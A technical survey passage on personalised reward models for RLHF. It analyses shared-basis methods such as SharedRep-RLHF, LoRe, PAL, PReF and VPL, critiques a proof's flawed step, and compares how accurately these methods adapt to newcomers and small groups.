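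Raising the rank to 2 removes the misfit for everyone. But only one group in a hundred uses the new direction, so ν drops from 0.99 to 0.01 and the factor 1/ν in the cost of B grows about a hundredfold. The group has exchanged a bias that no amount of data can remove for a direction that it must learn by itself. For a group with plenty of labels that is a good exchange, and for a group with fifty it may not be. (The bound gets worse for the other 99 groups too, although they don't use the new direction. That is an artefact of having a single ν for everybody.)

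### A bound that falls with everyone's labels

SharedRep-RLHF, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, gives each group much less to fit. Every group's reward is a mixture of K basis rewards:

r_g(x, y) = φ(x, y) · B w_g

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d features that a frozen language model computes for prompt x and answer y. Each column of B defines one basis reward, and B is trained on everyone's comparisons. The group weights w_g are K non-negative numbers that sum to one.

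Mukherjee and colleagues compare this with a separate linear model for each group, for which they take a bound from Zhu and colleagues (2023). Apart from a small regularisation term, the two bounds are

separate model: (error of group g)² ≤ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / n_g

shared model: (error of group g)² ≤ C′ · (d + log(1/δ)) / n

The paper's Lemma 3.3 gives the bound for the shared model, which is supposed to hold for every group. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, sharing would cut the bound on the group's squared error by a factor of 100, ignoring constants.

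An extreme case shows that this cannot be true in general. Suppose there are two basis rewards, one for positive reviews and one for concise reviews, and that millions of comparisons from other groups have determined both exactly. A new group has supplied no comparisons, and its members might care only about positivity or only about conciseness. The dataset is the same in both cases, so any training procedure produces the same w_g (or picks one at random), and in at least one case the error is at least half the distance between the two basis rewards. But the bound in Lemma 3.3 goes to zero as n grows.

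The loss function shows the same thing, because without comparisons from group g, every w_g fits the data equally well. One comparison barely narrows the choice of w_g, because it supplies at most one bit of information.

Another check is to make K at least as large as the number of groups. Each group can then have its own column of B, so the shared model can represent any collection of separate models. Nothing in the likelihood connects one group's estimate to another's labels, yet the lemma still implies that the error falls with n, because K does not appear in it. The experiments of Mukherjee and colleagues fit this case, with two groups and K = 2 on IMDb and K = 16 on GSM8K. Any benefit of sharing there must therefore come from how the network trains, not from a limit on the rewards it can represent.

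### The step that fails

The proof, in the paper's appendix, begins soundly. It compares the likelihood of the fitted model with that of the true one, and the quantity this comparison controls is

Σ over groups of (n_g / n) · (error of group g on its own comparisons)²

That is a weighted average, in which a group with 1% of the comparisons gets 1% of the weight and a group with no comparisons gets none. The proof then replaces the groups' separate error vectors with a single one and moves it outside the sum. This would be valid if all groups had the same error vector, but the set-up does not guarantee that.

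The weighted average alone implies only that a group's squared error is at most n/n_g times that average. For a group with 1% of the data, this factor is 100, which cancels the gain from sharing.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar average in their own proof. They then add the step that SharedRep-RLHF lacks, in which they hold B fixed and bound each group's remaining error using that group's data. The same reasoning applied to SharedRep-RLHF suggests a squared error of order

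K d / (n ν) + K / n_g

This is an argument by analogy, and neither paper proves it. With d = 4,096, K = 8, n = 10,000 and n_g = 100, and leaving out ν, the expression comes to 3.3 + 0.08, or about 3.4. A separate model would have 4,096/100, or about 41, and Lemma 3.3 would give 0.41. So Mukherjee and colleagues are probably right that sharing helps a small group a lot, provided other groups use the same basis rewards and the group has at least a few labels of its own. The expression is infinite when n_g = 0, as it should be for a group with no labels.

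Their other guarantees depend on the lemma. One is a theorem that SharedRep-RLHF outperforms separate models by at least a fixed margin once n is large, and another gives the total number of comparisons needed to serve the worst-off group nearly as well as possible. The theorem about the margin also assumes that, for every reward model in the permitted class, there is some prompt on which all answers differ in reward by at least a fixed amount. This assumption never holds as written, because the class includes B = 0, which gives every answer a reward of zero. A lower limit on the size of the rewards might repair it.

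### Why the share of the data matters

Suppose a group supplies a fixed share p of all n comparisons, so that n_g = p n. A separate model's squared error then falls as 1/(p n), and the lemma's bound for the shared model falls as 1/n. Both go to zero at the same rate as the dataset grows, so a group's error falling with the total number of comparisons is not an advantage specific to sharing.

The difference is the factor 1/p in the squared error, where p is the group's share of the comparisons. For the error itself, the factor is 1/√p, which is 2.2 for a group with a 20% share, 4.5 at 5% and 10 at 1%. Asymptotic notation treats such factors as constants and drops them, but dropping this one would hide how a small group's disadvantage depends on p.

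### Earlier results on shared representations

The idea that a group should pay only for its own few weights is older than this literature. Du and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, studied a regression problem with many data-rich source tasks and one target task with little data. When the tasks share k linear features of a d-dimensional input, the error on the target task is of order

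d k / n + k / n_g

where n counts the data from the source tasks and n_g those from the target task. Unlike the theorem for P-ShareLoRA, this result allows for unequal amounts of data from the start, so it is the closest match for a low-data group. It also has a condition that a minority may not meet. The source tasks must between them use all k features, or the shared part will lack something that the target task needs.

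Zhong and colleagues (2024) applied this structure to human feedback, with rewards that are linear in shared features and a separate set of weights for each person. Park and colleagues then allowed the features to be a general nonlinear function. The main difference between their analysis and that of Liu and colleagues is that each group must fit k weights of its own in the first and a matrix of k d₂ entries in the second.

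*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), which also combines a shared reward function with separate weights for each user, reports a much faster rate for regret, the reward lost by always giving the answer with the highest estimated score. In simulations with 10, 50 and 100 users, mean regret fell exponentially with the number of samples. This is consistent with the slower rates above, which use a different measure of error. If one answer is clearly better than the rest, a rough estimate is enough to rank it first, and regret is then zero even if the estimated rewards are still inaccurate. The theory behind the simulations requires users whose weights differ in ways that affect which answer is best. The simulated problem was small, with five-dimensional features, and mean regret can hide slow progress for a rare user.

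The term k/n_g suggests that a modest multiple of k comparisons is enough for a new group, or several dozen if k is 8, provided the comparisons are informative. But if two candidate sets of weights agree on nine prompts out of ten, only about five of 50 randomly chosen comparisons help tell them apart, and the majority of five noisy labels can still be wrong.

### Where real groups break the assumptions

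Equal sample sizes are the least realistic assumption. Liu and colleagues state that their analysis extends to groups of different sizes, but larger groups then have more influence on which directions B contains. Suppose three groups with 10,000 comparisons each need one direction, seven groups with 100 each need another, and B has room for one. If every group had the same amount of data, B would contain the direction that the seven groups need. With these sizes, the large groups' 30,000 comparisons outweigh the small groups' 700, and most of the groups go without the direction they need. Unequal sizes therefore increase small groups' misfit as well as the error from estimating their own part.

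The analyses also rely on groups judging similar material. Liu and colleagues draw every group's pairs of answers from the same distributions. Mukherjee and colleagues do not require this, but they measure each group's error on the pooled comparisons, to which a group with share p contributes only a fraction p. If a group asks about subjects that nobody else raises, its squared error on those subjects can be 1/p times the pooled figure. Multiplying the bound in Lemma 3.3 by this factor makes it of order d/n_g again, so even a correct version of the lemma would not guarantee such a group any improvement over a separate model on those subjects.

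Finally, the theorems assume the developer knows which group each comparison comes from. That is trivial when every labeler is a group of one, but a developer who has to infer the groups will make mistakes, and these harm small groups most. Suppose a group makes up 1% of annotators, everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, and the developer correctly classifies 99% of members and 99% of outsiders. The group will then be assigned as many outsiders as actual members, so half of the comparisons attributed to it will come from outsiders. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because half of the new ones will come from outsiders too.

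## Adapting to a new group by fitting a few weights

In the designs that Mukherjee and colleagues and Park and colleagues analysed, each group has only K numbers of its own. Several teams have used the same design to serve people who arrive after training has finished. The reward of group g is again a mixture of K basis rewards:

r_g(x, y) = w₁ R₁(x, y) + … + w_K R_K(x, y)

Developers first use everyone's comparisons to learn the basis rewards R₁ to R_K and each person's weights. For a newcomer, they freeze the basis rewards and fit only the newcomer's K weights. In most of the experiments, the newcomer is a single user, but the procedure is the same for a larger group.

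Because the basis rewards are frozen, each comparison reduces to K numbers, the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score on each basis reward. Fitting the group's weights is then a logistic regression with K inputs, which has no suboptimal local minima and takes very little computation.

### Fitting two weights

Suppose there are two basis rewards, and on some prompt the preferred answer beats the rejected one by (−1, +2). It scores 1 point lower on the first basis reward and 2 points higher on the second. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) put the preferred answer ahead by

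0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

which gives the person's choice a probability of 0.40. Weights of (0.4, 0.6) put it ahead by 0.8, and the probability is 0.69. So the label favours the second set of weights, but only by a factor of about 1.7.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. With two basis rewards, the weights are therefore (1 − t, t), with one free number, t. The lead in the example is then 3t − 1. If this is the newcomer's only label, the loss keeps falling until t = 1, so the fitted weights are (0, 1). Someone whose true weights are (0.4, 0.6) would pick the other answer 31% of the time, and the fit would then give (1, 0). Adding a second comparison with leads of (+2, −1) to the original label would move the estimate to (0.5, 0.5).

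*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) criticises this kind of fit for estimating each user's weights without considering which combinations are common among other users, and for returning a single set of weights with no indication of how reliable they are. Both criticisms apply to the example, where one label was enough to produce the most extreme weights allowed.

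LoRe builds its basis on Skywork-Reward, an existing reward model based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Skywork-Reward converts each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and Bose and colleagues keep it frozen. They use everyone's comparisons to learn only a matrix with K rows and 4,096 columns, in which each row defines one basis reward. They choose K between 2 and 50 by testing on held-out data.

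Their training loss averages over each user's comparisons before summing over users, so someone with 5,000 comparisons has no more influence on the basis than someone with 20, unlike in the ordinary loss. This doesn't help a group with few members.

### Prototype points and mappings

PAL is based on the ideal-point model from psychology, in which a person likes an option more the closer it is to some ideal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, build each newcomer's ideal from K prototype points p₁ to p_K. In the version called PAL-A, the reward is

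r_g(x, y) = − ‖ f(x, y) − f(a_g) ‖², with a_g = w₁ p₁ + … + w_K p_K

The function f places answers in a space where distance reflects how differently people judge them. Chen and colleagues learn f and the prototypes from everyone's data, then freeze both when adapting to a new person. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one.

Suppose f counts words and the two prototypes are at 50 and 200 words. A newcomer with equal weights has an ideal length of 125 words. Two basis rewards, −(length − 50)² and −(length − 200)², produce the same preference because their equal mixture also peaks at 125. Whenever f is linear, PAL-A is another way of writing a mixture of basis rewards, but the match is not exact when f is a neural network.

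PAL-B replaces the prototype points with K prototype mappings, g₁ to g_K, each of which turns the prompt into a direction:

r_g(x, y) = ⟨ f(y), w₁ g₁(x) + … + w_K g_K(x) ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when an answer's representation points in the direction the newcomer wants. That direction can vary with the prompt, so a person might want short answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of their own model because the formula is linear in the weights.

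### Learning where to start

A good starting point can keep one or two labels from producing extreme weights. *One Adapts to Any* trains for this with a method called Meta Reward Modeling, which rehearses the arrival of newcomers on the users it already has. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Copy the shared starting weights w₀ and adjust the copy with one gradient step on 10% of a user's comparisons.
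2. Measure the loss of the adjusted weights on the other 90%.
3. Change w₀ and the basis rewards in the direction that would have made this loss smaller.

A real newcomer's weights start at w₀ and change by one or a few gradient steps, while the basis rewards stay frozen. In the two-reward example, a step of size 0.1 moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.46, 0.58) instead of (0, 1). The label shifts the estimate, but the weights stay close to those typical of other users.

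The steps in the experiments may be very small. The PRISM runs use the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam's first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate. The adjusted model would then hardly differ from the common one unless the basis rewards take very large values. But accuracy on new users rose with the number of comparisons they provided, so the adjustment seems to have some effect.

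The method also gives extra weight to users who are hard to fit. It multiplies each user's loss L by

σ( (L − τ) / γ )

In the main experiments, τ is the median loss in the current batch and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the median gets a multiplier of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below gets 0.27. Each batch contains only two users, so a user counts as "hard to fit" if their loss is higher than the other user's. A user can also be hard to fit because their labels are inconsistent, in which case the larger multiplier gives more weight to noise.

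The gain from this emphasis was small. On new PRISM users, the full method reached 64.9% accuracy, and removing the emphasis lowered it to 64.5%. Fitting each user's weights without the learned starting point gave 63.1%. For the worst-served tenth of new users, accuracy averaged 37.9% with the emphasis and 37.2% without it. That difference is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

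Those low figures are hard to interpret, because selecting the users with the worst results also selects those who were unlucky. If the true accuracy were 65% for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37% by chance. PRISM users have only about three test dialogues each, so the low figures are not enough to show that the model is less accurate for these users than for others.

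### Choosing which questions to ask

The choice of questions matters when a newcomer can answer only ten or twenty. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, which uses the same weighted sum as LoRe but allows the weights to be negative and of any size. A penalty of (β/2) times the sum of their squares keeps the weights from growing without limit.

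After each answer, PReF refits the weights and computes how uncertain they still are. Write d for the K leads of one answer over the other in a pair. The method then forms the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + β I

where the sum runs over the pairs already answered, p is the probability the current weights give to the first answer, and I is the identity matrix. The uncertainty about a candidate pair is proportional to √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), and the next question is the pair for which it is largest.

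If the newcomer's first label is for the comparison (−1, +2) and β = 0.1, the fitted weights are about (−0.56, 1.13). The uncertainty is then 3.7 for another pair with the same leads and 7.1 for a pair with leads of (2, 1), which is at right angles to the first. PReF would therefore request a label for the second pair next. It computes the most uncertain direction and has a language model generate two answers that differ along it, so it doesn't have to find such a pair in a dataset.

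How informative a question is depends on which weights the method allows. Under LoRe's constraint, every allowed set of weights gives the first answer in a (2, 1) pair a probability between 0.73 and 0.88, so the newcomer's choice would reveal little. A pair on which the two basis rewards disagree would reveal more.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. For a low-data group, that is a large reduction in the number of questions needed, but the developer must be able to question the group's members. A developer who has only 50 old comparisons from a group can't choose which questions were asked.

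PReF also needs training data in which many people have judged the same pairs of answers. In PRISM the users judged different material, so Shenfeld and colleagues added about 50 synthetic judgments from language models for each prompt. On this augmented data, with 40 labels per new user, using more than six basis rewards brought little further improvement.

### Accuracy for newcomers

The table below compares each method with a pooled model tested on the same newcomers. For the TL;DR rows with LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling, the basis comes from 20 labelers with 100 comparisons each. The LoRe reruns are from *One Adapts to Any*.

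| Method and data | Pretrained model | Labels per newcomer | Accuracy | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM (α = 0.001) | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe, TL;DR | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 50 | 66.2% | 60.0% |
| LoRe, PRISM | Skywork-Reward, 8B | About 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| LoRe rerun, TL;DR | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 50 | 68.6% | 67.8% |
| LoRe rerun, PRISM | Skywork-Reward, 8B | Half of the user's dialogues | 63.1% | 64.2% |
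| Meta Reward Modeling, TL;DR | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 50 | 69.0% | 67.8% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, PRISM | Skywork-Reward, 8B | Half of the user's dialogues | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| PAL, TL;DR relabelled by length | OPT, 350M | 10 | 91.6% | 55.4% |

The two evaluations of LoRe on PRISM give conflicting results. LoRe beats the pooled model by 10 points in its own paper, with fewer than four comparisons per newcomer, but loses by about 1 point in the rerun. Its accuracy on the users it was trained on also fell, from 71.0% to 63.0%. Even the unmodified Skywork-Reward model scored differently in the two papers, at 57.3% and 59.5% on new PRISM users and at 57.3% and 62.6% on new TL;DR labelers. The two teams must have prepared or scored the data differently, but that alone does not explain why LoRe's lead disappeared.

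The results on TL;DR are closer to each other. LoRe's lead over the pooled model in the original paper was 6.2 points with 100 comparisons per training labeler and 2.4 points with 150, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 points in the rerun. Fitting a few weights probably helps new labelers on this data, but the gain could be less than a point.

PAL's result looks far better, but its task is much easier. The labels in this version of TL;DR follow a rule instead of recording what people chose. Under that rule, a majority of the users prefer the longer summary and a minority prefer the shorter one. With two prototypes, a newcomer's ten labels only have to determine one number, and in practice they only have to show whether the person prefers longer or shorter summaries. The pooled baseline is a language model trained by direct preference optimization. Chen and colleagues also compare PAL with a personalised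 version of the same training, which does no better than the pooled baseline on newcomers (about 55%) because it treats them all alike.

Accuracy should rise with the number of labels, and most papers plot this relationship. Chen and colleagues find that PAL's accuracy on new users matches its accuracy on existing users after 20 labels. In the LoRe paper, PAL's curve is almost flat, while LoRe's rises steadily on all three datasets. In *One Adapts to Any*, LoRe improves noticeably only once new users supply more examples, and Meta Reward Modeling has its clearest advantage when they supply very few.

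Exact figures are available for PReF at three points. Shenfeld and colleagues tested it on Attributes, a dataset in which language models play users with assigned tastes. They built the basis on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. VPL, a rival method from 2024, uses an encoder to turn a user's comparisons into a list of numbers.

| Answers from the newcomer | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
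| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

PReF gains 6 points between five and ten answers but only 2 between ten and twenty. The paper's text describes the scores as a measure of how well the reward model separates preferred from rejected responses, while the caption calls them win rates over unpersonalised responses. With fewer than ten answers, PReF was 10 to 15 points better than a pooled model at separating preferred from rejected responses. A separate model for each user needed about 25 times as much data to match PReF.

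Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a study with 28 volunteers. Each volunteer answered 15 questions, from which PReF fitted the weights, and then chose 15 times between a default response from GPT-4o and a version adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%. This is good evidence that 15 answers can improve the responses real people get. But the study compared the adapted responses only with the default, so some of the gain may come from changes that most volunteers would have liked, such as a different length. Giving some volunteers responses adapted to another person's weights would show how much of the gain depends on using their own.

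### Preferences that no weights can express

All these methods can represent only mixtures of the basis rewards. Suppose one basis reward measures brevity and the other politeness, and a new group cares only about whether an answer names its sources. If two answers are equally brief and polite but only one names its sources, their leads are (0, 0), and every set of weights gives each answer a probability of 0.5, no matter how many labels the group provides.

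Other pairs do differ in brevity or politeness, and for these the constraint on LoRe's weights makes its predictions worse. PReF can set both weights to zero to represent a group indifferent to both qualities, but LoRe's weights must sum to one. For a pair with leads of (2, 1), LoRe must therefore give the first answer a probability of at least 0.73, even if the group picks it only half the time. The best-fitting weights still give a confident prediction based on qualities the group doesn't care about.

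LoRe's constraint also prevents it from reversing a preference that all its basis rewards share. Suppose everyone in the training data liked long answers to some degree, so that both basis rewards favour length, and a new group prefers short ones. In one pair, the longer answer scores higher by 2 on the first basis reward and by 1 on the second, and the group picks the shorter answer. The closest LoRe can get is with weights of (0, 1), which still give the longer answer a probability of 0.73. PReF can fit the group because it allows negative weights. LoRe can avoid the problem if the training data include people with both preferences, as in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, because it can then learn a basis reward for each.

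The same limit applies to PAL. If the prototypes are at 50 and 200 words, PAL can estimate a newcomer's ideal length as 200 words at most, even if it is really 300. Given a choice between answers of 180 and 300 words, this person would choose the longer one, but the model would always predict the shorter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that PAL will not generalise to new users outside the convex hull of the prototypes, meaning the set of all weighted averages of the prototypes. They suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of users arrive, but learning a new prototype would require far more labels than fitting a few weights.

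P-ShareLoRA's theory represents this error as the group's own misfit, b_g. The usual symptom is accuracy that plateaus at a low level. Noisy labels produce the same symptom, so a developer would need to check whether group members agree with one another on repeated pairs. If they agree and the model is still wrong, the basis is probably missing something.

### How new the newcomers were

Whether a basis lacks something a newcomer needs depends mainly on who supplied the training comparisons. In their experiments, LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling split one population at random into existing users and newcomers, so people like the newcomers helped train the basis.

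This is clearest on PersonalLLM at α = 0.001, where Bose and colleagues trained on 1,000 near-copies of the ten reward models, or about 100 of each type. A newcomer's nine labels are mostly needed to identify which of ten types the newcomer belongs to, and the basis already covers all ten. That takes about 3.3 bits, and nine labels can supply up to nine. The labels are also free of noise and, as in Zhao and colleagues' version, include no close calls. Under these conditions, 93.3% accuracy is a good result for recognising known types. The researchers could test a missing type with little extra work by leaving all copies of one reward model out of the training data and using them as the newcomers.

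PReF's Attributes data contain a mild version of such a test. Each user has two traits, drawn from seven attributes with two opposite traits each, such as a taste for long or for short answers. This gives 84 possible users, and 12 of them share any given trait. The test users did not appear in training, but some training users almost certainly shared each of their traits. The method therefore has to handle new combinations of familiar traits, which a weighted sum is well suited to do.

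The study with 28 volunteers comes closer to a real test, because its basis came entirely from the simulated users. The basis still captured enough of the volunteers' tastes to improve the answers they received. However, the traits in Attributes, such as length and formality, are ones that many people care about, and the study does not report results for anyone known to have a preference outside them.

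Neither these experiments nor PAL's TL;DR test, which has only two rules, deliberately excluded a type of user from the training data and then introduced it as a new one. They therefore provide little evidence about a group whose preferences are truly new to the basis.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They use the same weighted sum with frozen features, and state that it can adapt to an individual even if the training data do not reflect that person's preferences. This is possible only when a new mixture of those features can express the person's preferences.

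Their theory also suggests how to make gaps in the basis less likely. With m raters who give n labels each, their bound on the difference between the training loss and the loss over the whole population shrinks roughly as

√( (V_within / n + V_between) / m )

V_within measures how much the loss varies among one rater's comparisons, and V_between how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. More labels per rater reduce only the first term. If V_within is four times V_between and the budget is 10,000 labels, 10,000 raters with one label each give a bound about 4.6 times smaller than 100 raters with 100 labels each. (The formula is for a fixed reward model. In practice a single label says almost nothing about that rater's own weights, so the best number per rater is probably higher than one.)

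The number of raters matters even more for a small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 raters has a 37% chance of including none of its members, however many labels each rater gives. With 1,000 raters that chance is about 1 in 23,000.

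## Adapting by showing examples instead of fitting weights

Fitting even eight weights to a new group is a small training run, with a loss to minimise and a step size to choose. The main alternative changes no weights. The developer gives the group's comparisons to the reward model as an extra input, and one network serves everybody:

r_g(x, y) = r(x, y, C_g)

Here C_g can be the comparisons themselves, a written summary of them, or a code computed from them. Some teams train the network to use C_g with data from many people, hiding some of each person's labels and having the network predict them from the rest. Others rely on in-context learning, the general ability of large language models to follow examples in a prompt.

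### Inferring a code

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced VPL, the method that Shenfeld and colleagues used as a rival to PReF. It computes a score in three steps:

1. A language model turns each prompt and answer into a vector.
2. An encoder combines the vectors and labels of a person's comparisons into a probability distribution over a code z, a short list of numbers.
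3. The reward model draws z from that distribution, attaches it to the vector of a new answer, and returns a score.

Training maximises

average of log σ( r(x, y⁺, z) − r(x, y⁻, z) ) − KL( q(z | C_g) ‖ p(z) )

where q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed distribution that is the same for everyone. The second term penalises the encoder for moving away from p, so a person's labels affect the code only if they improve the predictions by more than the penalty.

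Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UF-P-2, a dataset with two types of simulated user, one preferring the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. Each user's context was a handful of labels, which the researchers compare to answering two to eight survey questions. With GPT-2 as its base model, VPL reached 74.75% accuracy, against 49.84% for a pooled model. The pooled model could hardly beat chance because the researchers had removed the comparisons on which the two types agree. VPL still beat the pooled model after they flipped a quarter of the context labels. It did only as well as the pooled model when they flipped half, because the labels then carried no information.

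The training objective also has an easy but useless solution in which the encoder outputs p for everyone. The penalty is then zero, and the reward model learns to ignore z and becomes a pooled model. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that VPL can collapse this way. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in all of a user's comparisons tests for this collapse. The average code should move to roughly the mirror-image position, but it hardly moves if the encoder has collapsed.

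### Predicting some answers from others

A year before VPL, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, trained a network to predict a group's preferences directly from examples of its other preferences. Their method, GPO, uses a small transformer separate from the main language model. Each example pairs a vector representing a question and an answer with the share of the group that chose that answer. For a new answer, the transformer predicts this share from the examples. The number of examples varies at random during training, so the transformer learns to work with few or many.

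The tests used opinion surveys, with 15 or 20 examples per group depending on the language model. GPO matched the groups' answers better than either a language model fine-tuned separately on each group's examples or a separate reward model for each group. The reward models did worse than the fine-tuned language models, and Zhao, Dang and Grover suspect overfitting.

All these methods had the same number of examples from the target group, but GPO had also learned from 40% to 80% of the other groups, while the separate models had learned from none. The result is therefore mainly evidence for sharing across groups, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that fitted weights also beat separate models. A fair comparison would have tested GPO against a set of basis rewards learned from the same groups, with K weights fitted to the 15 examples.

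One baseline, a language model fine-tuned to use examples in its prompt, did learn from other groups. It came closest to GPO, which was 7.1% ahead on US demographic groups. Putting the examples in the prompt of a language model without such training gave worse results than using no examples.

### Steering activations

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) puts labelled examples into a language model's internal activations. The method runs the examples through the model and averages the output of each attention head, one of the units that pass information between words. It then selects the heads that matter for the judgement, using a search of 600 optimisation steps. To score a new answer, it inserts the stored averages at those heads, prompts the model to judge whether the answer meets the criterion, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

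The paper compares steering with a rank-16 LoRA adapter, using 130 examples for each. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 77.24% accuracy with steering and 73.56% with the adapter. The model reached 71.97% when prompted without any examples.

Steering reached 76.06% with only 12 examples and 75.98% with 40. So few examples probably can't teach the model a new preference and may mainly show it what kind of judgement to make. RewardBench also treats one answer in each pair as correct for everyone, so the comparison with LoRA gives little information about a group whose taste differs from the majority's. According to the paper, steering should work best for well-specified criteria, such as safety.

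Although the weights stay fixed, each new criterion still needs its own optimisation run and stored vectors, so in practice this is similar to keeping a small adapter for each group.

### Written personas

A summary in plain language has the advantage that the user can read and correct it. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, build one from a user's comparisons, typically between 5 and 15 of them:

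1. A language model guesses which answer the user preferred in each comparison and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess.
2. The model writes a persona, a short description of the user, from the remaining explanations.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method tries ten selections of the user's comparisons and keeps the one that best predicts some held-out labels.

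The persona and the selected comparisons then go into the prompt of a language model that acts as the judge.

With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real users' conversations and votes, the judge's accuracy was 56.7% without personal information and 53.7% with the persona alone. It was 62.0% with the selected comparisons, whether or not the persona was added. At 8 billion parameters, personas helped after a larger model optimised the instructions for writing them. Accuracy rose from 53.7% without personal information to 59.2% with the persona alone and 61.6% with both. The 95% intervals are about four points either way.

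Ryan and colleagues also report that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rises by about 0.8 points with each additional comparison. But for each number of comparisons they include only users who supplied at least that many, so the set of users also changes as the number increases.

### Costs

| Method | Work once per group | Extra work for each answer scored |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | A logistic regression with K inputs | A weighted sum of K scores |
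| VPL | One pass of the comparisons through the encoder | A few more inputs to the reward model's last part |
| GPO | Computing a vector for each example | A small transformer processes the examples |
| Activation steering | Averaging activations, then 600 optimisation steps | Replacing the output of the selected heads |
| Persona and comparisons | Repeated trials of prompts, plus one call to write the persona | A longer prompt, and written reasoning before the verdict |
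| Comparisons in the prompt | None | The language model processes all of them |

An operator can save part of the last two costs by storing the model's intermediate results for the fixed part of the prompt.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, timed some of these options on batches of 32 samples. Their method, which keeps the comparisons out of the prompt when scoring, was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as including them there and 6 to 10 times as fast as fine-tuning for each user. Fine-tuning is slow because of the training, but a group that returns often can reuse the result, so the time saved by avoiding training soon disappears.

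### Accuracy against fitted weights

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest comparison. Every method predicts simulated users' choices from their past comparisons and is built on the same two small language models. Meta Reward Modeling represents the approach of fitting weights. PLUS learns to write text summaries of users. UF-P-4 is a version of UF-P-2 with four types of user. Each cell gives the figure for Qwen2.5 0.5B first, then the one for Llama 3.2 1B.

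| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9% / 49.9% | 58.4% / 58.5% | 48.8% / 50.0% |
| Comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% / 51.9% | 60.5% / 60.1% | 51.1% / 56.0% |
| PLUS | 51.8% / 51.4% | 58.9% / 58.7% | 50.7% / 50.8% |
| GPO | 50.5% / 50.8% | 55.4% / 56.6% | 50.3% / 50.1% |
| VPL | 50.2% / 50.2% | 57.7% / 58.6% | 50.1% / 50.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% / 70.7% | 59.4% / 62.3% | 58.2% / 57.4% |
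| P-TTT (Wang and colleagues) | 75.4% / 74.5% | 64.0% / 64.6% | 61.3% / 62.5% |

Fitting weights beats putting comparisons in the prompt by 16 to 19 points on UF-P-2, where a user's labels only need to show which of two types the user is. Elsewhere, fitting weights ranges from 7 points ahead to slightly behind. VPL scores about 50% on UF-P-2, compared with nearly 75% in its own paper. A collapsed encoder would produce this result, but differences in the base model or set-up could also explain it.

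Wang and colleagues suggest that the examples in the prompt helped so little because the model relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before, instead of learning which answers the user preferred. When they reversed the labels in the users' past comparisons, only 14% of the initially correct predictions changed on average. On UF-P-2, reversing one user type's labels produces the other type's, so a model that used the labels properly should have changed nearly all of its predictions there. The examples raised Qwen's training accuracy on UF-P-2 from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%.

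A network can receive the labels in a form that is harder to misread. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a transformer the difference between the two answers' features, next to the label. P-TTT goes further and writes each comparison into a weight matrix of the reward model by adding

η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ are internal vectors for the preferred and rejected answers, v is an output direction learned from everyone's data, and η is a step size. Reversing every label reverses the whole correction. Summed over a user's comparisons, the correction is v times a single row of numbers. That is a rank-1 adapter, with v as the shared matrix B and the row as the user's own W_g, except that one pass through the comparisons produces the row and no gradient descent is needed. So the most accurate method in the table does change weights for each user.

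These results may understate how well examples in the prompt work, because the two language models are very small by current standards. In Ryan and colleagues' experiments, selected comparisons helped larger judges more. They changed accuracy on Chatbot Arena by −1.1 points at 3 billion parameters, +1.4 at 8 billion and +5.3 at 70 billion. On PRISM the gains were 0.1, 2.1 and 3.4 points.

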